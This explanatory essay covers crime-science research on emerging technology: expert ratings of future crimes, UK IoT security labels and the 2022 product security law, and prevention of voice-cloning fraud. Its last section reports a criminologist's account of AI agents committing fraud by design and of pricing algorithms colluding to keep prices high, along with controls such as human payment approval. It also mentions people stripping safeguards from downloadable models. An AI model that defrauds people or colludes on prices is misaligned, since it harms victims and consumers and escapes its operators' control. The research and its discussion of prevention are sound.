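The cryptocurrency workshop was the most practical of these. Small groups each invented a fraud, then swapped schemes and worked out how to stop the one they received. They generally found it easier to devise the frauds than to defeat them. Participants thought the most profitable and feasible schemes were ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the pump-and-dump, in which promoters talk up a cheap coin and then sell their own holdings. They rated pump-and-dumps the least harmful of the five frauds they considered, perhaps because they thought buyers should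 know the risk.

Researchers had written most about Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money, while these experts worried more about ransomware and fake wallets for storing coins. Earlier academic studies had found that ransomware wasn't especially profitable, but Trozze and colleagues note that more recent industry reports supported the experts. This suggests that practitioners can notice a change before it appears in journals.

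In the metaverse study, the experts added eight threats to the 22 the researchers had found in the literature. One of the eight was the live, immersive streaming of child sexual abuse, which the first panel later rated as the greatest risk. That panel included four people from the voluntary sector, which had no delegates at the AI workshop. Johnson has since examined the subject more closely with Nichola Copson. *A scoping review of metaverse-facilitated child sexual abuse* (Copson and Johnson, 2025) draws together 28 sources.

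The two metaverse panels broadly agreed. The correlation between their risk scores was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. They differed most clearly on money laundering, which only the police panel agreed would be both very harmful and easy to commit. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the panels had worked independently, but the second panel heard shortened versions of the same presentations and rated the list that the first panel had completed.

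The biotechnology study is a better test because its two panels came from very different backgrounds. One included professionals in fields such as national security, and the other included people such as biohackers, who experiment with biology in unexpected ways. Elgabry and colleagues used the Delphi method, which collects opinions over several rounds without revealing who holds them. Both panels strongly expected criminals to exploit the computer systems of hospitals and medical devices, and both wanted more public education and more security funding. The less traditional panel produced more scenarios and a wider range of views. Unusual experts may therefore be most useful at the start, when researchers are still listing possible crimes.

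More recent work on robots has paid greater attention to prevention. *Social Robots and Future Crime*, a literature review, found 18 threats and 17 possible countermeasures in 388 publications. The Centre then planned a workshop for December 2024 to catalogue both, according to *social robotics and crime sandpit event*, an invitation from the technology trade association techUK to its members. Participants in the expert study, which probably came out of that workshop, rated countermeasures as well as crimes. They thought the most promising countermeasures were registration or identity markers for robots, risk assessment before robots come into wide use, and cybersecurity.

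### The limits of expert rating

The experts in these rating exercises were not asked to estimate the probability that a given crime would reach a given level by a given date, so their accuracy cannot be measured as a weather forecaster's can. Researchers can say that a crime has grown or that a panel overlooked one, but not whether "high" was the right rating.

Numerical scales can also hide large differences. The metaverse study calculated risk by multiplying harm by expected frequency, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The first panel gave attacks on physical infrastructure 8.42 for harm and 3.41 for frequency, a risk of about 29. Copyright infringement got 3.52 and 6.80, a risk of about 24. The two risks are close because a ten-point scale cannot show that a major attack on infrastructure might do thousands of times as much damage as a copied design.

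Experts are often unsure of their ratings, so Gómez-Quintero and colleagues gave more weight to confident answers. They acknowledged earlier research that questioned whether confident forecasters are more accurate, but reported that the weighting had not distorted their results. In the cryptocurrency workshop, answers appeared anonymously on a large screen as people gave them, so people who answered late could have followed earlier answers. The Delphi method's anonymity offers some protection against experts copying a prominent colleague, but their answers may still be similar because they have read the same news.

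The ratings also depend on how widely people adopt the technology, which crime experts have no special ability to predict. At the cryptocurrency workshop, some participants expected a fully cashless society within ten years, while others thought it unlikely. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues cited a forecast that the metaverse would be an $800 billion industry by 2024, but also a scenario in which it remained a specialist market. In that case, the crimes they describe could still happen, but there would be far fewer of them.

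## Can security be designed into connected devices and AI?

Crime scientists have taken early design furthest with internet-connected household devices, such as cameras, televisions, thermostats and door locks, but criminals still exploited them first. In 2016 attackers used malicious software called Mirai to take over cameras and home routers that still had their factory passwords. They then used the devices to send online services, including Netflix and Twitter, more requests than they could handle.

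In *What is security worth to consumers?*, Blythe, Johnson and Manning (2020) explain why manufacturers had done so little to prevent such attacks. Secure devices cost more to make, and a firm that takes time to add security may lose the market to a faster rival. An attack like Mirai also harms other people more than the owner of the hijacked camera, so the owner has little reason to pay for protection. Buyers who did want a secure device could not easily tell which ones were secure.

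### What buyers could find out

Between 2017 and 2019 Johnson and John Blythe ran a series of studies on whether better information could change this. In one, they read the manuals and support pages of 270 devices from 220 manufacturers to see what a buyer could learn. *Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumers* reports that none of the material they read stated how long the manufacturer would supply security updates. The material covered Wi-Fi encryption for 20% of the devices and privacy features for only 10%. These figures measure disclosure rather than security, so a well-protected camera with an uninformative manual would have done badly.

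The Centre also reviewed the crimes that connected devices might make possible. An early review found risks including burglary, stalking and domestic violence. *A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (Brown, Tuptuk and colleagues, 2025) covered 543 publications and added fraud, identity theft and the hijacking of devices to generate cryptocurrency.

Of the 253 publications that focused on attacks, only five offered real-world evidence. Another 163 used laboratory experiments or simulations, and 85 relied on speculation. Researchers therefore know far more about which attacks are possible than about which ones happen, though attacks may still be common, since academics seldom see criminals at work.

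### Would buyers pay for security?

Blythe and colleagues asked 971 British adults how much more they would pay for a device if it suffered 50% or 90% fewer security incidents. The average answer ranged from 14% of the price for a £500 television to 62.5% for a £40 router. But people offered the 90% reduction were not willing to pay significantly more than those offered 50%. The researchers suggest that their sample may have been too small, or that people could not judge the offer without knowing how common incidents were. People may also have been mainly expressing approval of security, and might pay much less in a shop.

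Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) ran a more realistic test in *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*. They recruited 3,000 British adults and excluded 82 who failed attention checks. Each person made 20 imaginary purchases, choosing one of three versions of a device or none at all. The versions differed in price, features and whether they had a security label. Each person saw only one of seven labels.

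The table shows how each label changed the odds of someone choosing a device, compared with the same device without a label. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Label | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Grade A, on a scale from A to G | 3.56 |
| Grade D | 2.22 |
| Grade G | 0.84 |
| Seal of approval from an existing scheme for physical security | 3.09 |
| Long period of updates, no sharing of personal data | 5.21 |
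| The same information with a security icon | 5.46 |
| Short period of updates, personal data shared | 2.09 |

Premium features had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by about 12 on average. Even so, for two of the information labels, people were willing to pay roughly as much as for premium features, except on televisions.

The last row is awkward for supporters of labels, because a label that disclosed poor support and data sharing still doubled the odds of a sale. People put the chance that someone could hack even a grade A device at 43% on average, so they did not think that a label made a device safe. They may have preferred some information to none. The maker of a mediocre device could therefore gain by using a voluntary label. Compulsory labels would remove that advantage, because buyers would compare one label with another.

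The best label design is also uncertain. In *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (2024), Caven, Zhang and colleagues at Indiana University tested four designs on 500 people. Participants first expected the more detailed labels to help them most, but moved towards simpler ones after using the labels to compare products.

### From a voluntary code to a law

In March 2018 the British government published its *Secure by Design* report. According to *They're all about pushing the products and shiny things* (2021), the report called for manufacturers to build in strong security so that the burden of securing devices would no longer fall on consumers. The report included a draft code of practice with 13 guidelines, which the government adopted that October but did not require manufacturers to follow.

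The government then considered which parts to make compulsory. *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis* (2020) describes a plan to require three practices by law and leave a security label voluntary. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and ministers set out the detailed requirements in 2023 regulations, which took effect on 29 April 2024.

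*Regulations*, the government's guide for businesses, lists the three requirements. Manufacturers may not use universal or easily guessed passwords. They must publish a way to report security problems and state the minimum period for which they will supply updates. The law exempts several kinds of product, including medical devices, smart meters, most laptops and, since February 2025, most vehicles. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey commissioned by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), gives the maximum fine as £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus daily penalties for continued breaches.

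Many manufacturers were not ready for the law. Just before it took effect, 52% of those in the DSIT survey had met the password requirement for all their products, and 27% had published update periods for all of them. The true figures may have been lower, because only 33 of the 394 manufacturers the researchers identified took part, and some refused for fear of revealing that they did not comply. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reported that the testing firm SafeShark had found failings in 92 of 124 products within days of the deadline. SafeShark sells compliance testing, so it had an interest in publicising failures.

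The number of manufacturers worldwide that give researchers a way to report flaws has since grown slowly but steadily, according to Moor (2026), writing for the IoT Security Foundation. But the regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), lists no enforcement actions under the product security law for October 2025 to March 2026. The actions it published for that period concern construction products, toys and children's foaming soap. The list may be incomplete because OPSS adds to it periodically, and OPSS may also have persuaded firms to comply without formal action.

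### How much did UCL contribute?

UCL wrote *Digital technologies for societal security*, an account of its own influence, for a national assessment of research. It describes the effect of Johnson's consumer research on British policy as fundamental. UCL removed some of the supporting text before publication, and the remaining example is from Canada, where a policy group discussed the research at length.

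Other people did more to shape the code. The ministry then responsible wrote it with the National Cyber Security Centre and outside experts. Three of its advisers, Irina Brass, Madeline Carr and Leonie Tanczer, were UCL academics, but they worked in a different department from Johnson. His survey of 270 devices could not have inspired the code, because the researchers assessed the devices against the code.

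Johnson's team worked with the ministry, and its findings supported the case for regulation by showing how little buyers could learn about a device's security for themselves. But the team's most distinctive research was on labels, which the government chose not to make compulsory.

### Has the law reduced crime?

Nobody has yet shown that the law has worked. The surveys and product tests measure compliance, and the government is still collecting evidence. Officials reviewing the law asked businesses in August 2026 about its costs and its effects on firms and consumers, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

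Measuring crime would be difficult. Blythe and colleagues noted that nobody knew the underlying rate of security incidents, so there is no reliable baseline. An owner may never learn that a camera was used in an attack. Attackers can also use devices in many countries, so safer cameras in Britain may do little to protect British websites.

The password rule should make some attacks harder, because it removes the weakness that Mirai exploited. But attackers had begun to adapt long before the rule existed. Reaper, a successor to Mirai discovered in 2017, used known software flaws instead of guessing passwords. Updates can fix such flaws, but the law only requires manufacturers to say how long they will provide updates, so a firm can comply by promising a very short period.

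The law also arrived more than seven years after Mirai. DSIT cites an estimate that British households already averaged nine connected devices in 2020. The rules covered unsold stock, which manufacturers complained they might have to scrap, but didn't change devices already in people's homes. Crime scientists had hoped for much more than security built into later products after a crime harvest had begun.

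### Acting earlier on AI

Johnson argued in 2024 that academics, police and governments had been reactive in identifying new crimes and finding ways to prevent them. Bowers and Johnson made the same criticism about AI. They welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023, but thought such action should ideally have come almost five years earlier. That would have been around the time of the Dawes Centre's AI workshop.

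An earlier declaration would probably have prevented little crime by itself. The signatories agreed to cooperate on the risks of AI but did not require anyone to change a product. Britain's experience with connected devices suggests that governments then need a long time to turn general principles into rules that a regulator can enforce.

Bowers and Johnson propose a checklist, CRIMEFACE, for police use of technology. It extends the Institute's EMMIE framework to tools that are too new to have a research record. It covers whether a tool reduces crime, how the public will react, how easily a force can adopt it and whether it could be misused or backfire. It also covers cost, how soon the tool will become obsolete, whether it will work in other settings, and ethics. They expect hard data to be rare, so they suggest using expert opinion, public surveys and citizen panels. The checklist could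 stop a police force from buying a poor tool, but they did not design it to guide AI companies in making safer products.

### An example: fraud with a cloned voice

Situational prevention offers more direct guidance to companies. Bowers and Johnson's concerns include fraud by voice impersonation, such as fake kidnappings in which a parent might hear what sounds like their captive child. The offender has to obtain a recording, clone the voice, reach the victim, win the victim's trust and collect the money, and different companies control different steps.

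The measures in this table are an illustration of how the five strategies might apply, not proposals from the Institute.

| Strategy | Possible measure | Who could act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the effort | Require the speaker to read out a random sentence before the software will clone the voice | Model provider | Offenders can use software without the check |
| Raise the risk | Trace suspicious calls and keep records that link a cloned voice to a customer | Phone network and model provider | Offenders may use false identities or call from abroad |
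| Cut the reward | Delay an unusual payment to a new account | Bank | Some honest payments will also be late |
| Cut provocation | Settle grievances before an employee or customer seeks revenge | Employer or business | Most fraudsters want money, not revenge |
| Remove excuses | Remind users that they need permission to clone a voice | Model provider | A committed fraudster will ignore it |

The first measure is practical, but not all providers use it. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no effective technical check on whether the speaker had consented. A provider has little financial reason to add one, because the victim of voice-cloning fraud is not its customer.

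Banks have a stronger motive. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most individuals whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so each saves money by stopping the fraud.

Another advantage of a payment delay is that the bank doesn't need to detect AI, because the delay can work however the offender produced the voice. Fraudsters might respond by asking for gift cards or cryptocurrency, so evaluators would have to look for displacement to those methods. The delay also wouldn't stop someone from using a cloned voice to spread a political lie, since no payment is involved.

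### Where AI differs from a camera

A method that starts with one highly specific crime is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model than to a security camera, because the camera has a few known functions while the model can help with an enormous range of tasks. For example, the same model can draft emails for a company or a fraudster, and the wording may be almost identical.

A crime scientist would probably reply that nobody has to secure the model against crime in general. Designers tackled car and phone theft without trying to prevent every offence that involves a car or a phone. For voice fraud, the bank may be a better place to intervene than the model. This argument is persuasive where a crime depends on a later step that someone can block. It is less persuasive for sexual abuse imagery, where producing the image is already a serious harm, so prevention has to start with the model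 or the person using it.

Freely downloadable models pose a different problem because their developers cannot withdraw copies or force users to install a safer version. The developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy on their own equipment. Users can also alter a model to remove its safeguards.

The likely reply is that prevention need not be perfect, because many offenders will not take the trouble to modify a model, and those who do may still need a phone network, a website or a bank. But that effort is a weak barrier when one skilled person can modify a model and share it with thousands of unskilled people, much as the makers of relay devices equipped car thieves. Downloadable weights therefore strengthen the case for testing a model before release, when its developer can still decide what to publish.

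Rapid change is a problem even when everyone agrees on a remedy. Britain took six years to get from a draft code to an enforceable ban on guessable passwords. Campedelli (2025) writes in *A Criminology of Machines* that five-year-old research can be fatally outdated in some areas of AI. Participants in Johnson and Blythe's workshops had noticed a milder version of this problem with connected devices. A device's security changes after it leaves the factory, so its label might have to change too.

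Crime scientists could respond by focusing on the parts of a crime that change slowly. Voice-cloning software may improve every few months, but a fraudster still has to persuade someone to hand over something valuable. Governments could also adopt the kind of standard Ekblom favoured for locks and specify a result, such as a low rate of successful fraud. A regulator would then need to measure that result, which Britain has not managed to do for connected devices.

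### When the AI itself breaks the rules

Campedelli, a criminologist at the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, thinks criminology should stop treating AI only as a tool. He is concerned with AI agents, which can plan and act with little supervision, and especially with groups of agents that interact. He distinguishes two routes to unlawful behaviour. People may deliberately build agents to commit crimes, such as a team in which one agent finds vulnerable people, another gains their trust and a third takes their money. Harmful behaviour may also emerge without anyone planning it. One of his examples is pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market that learned to keep prices high together.

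He asks whether theories about human offenders can explain such behaviour. He focuses on theories that people learn crime from those around them, and says agents may imitate one another much faster than people do, without guilt or empathy to restrain them. He also warns that machine learning is very different from human social learning, so the theories may need substantial changes.

Opportunity theory may transfer more easily, because it depends less on an offender's character or upbringing. If people build an agent for fraud, they are the offenders and the agent is one of their resources. If an agent breaks the law unexpectedly, its operator can still limit its opportunities, whatever caused the behaviour. For example, requiring human approval for every payment would prevent the agent from emptying an account on its own.

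Some of the five strategies would need rethinking. A small increase in effort can discourage a casual thief, but software may be able to repeat a failed attempt thousands of times with little effort. A warning about punishment may have no effect on an AI agent, although monitoring could still let a person stop it. Firm limits on access therefore look more promising than measures that rely on discouraging the offender.

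Price collusion is harder to block because each agent may only be doing something it has permission to do. Setting a price is lawful, and no single price change has to look suspicious. An operator could prevent the collusion by taking away the agents' power to set prices, but that would defeat the purpose of using them. A regulator might limit how often prices can change or what information the agents receive about competitors, but would first have to work out which feature of the market made the collusion possible. Campedelli expects that to be difficult, since investigators may not understand how each agent reached its decisions or how the agents influenced one another.
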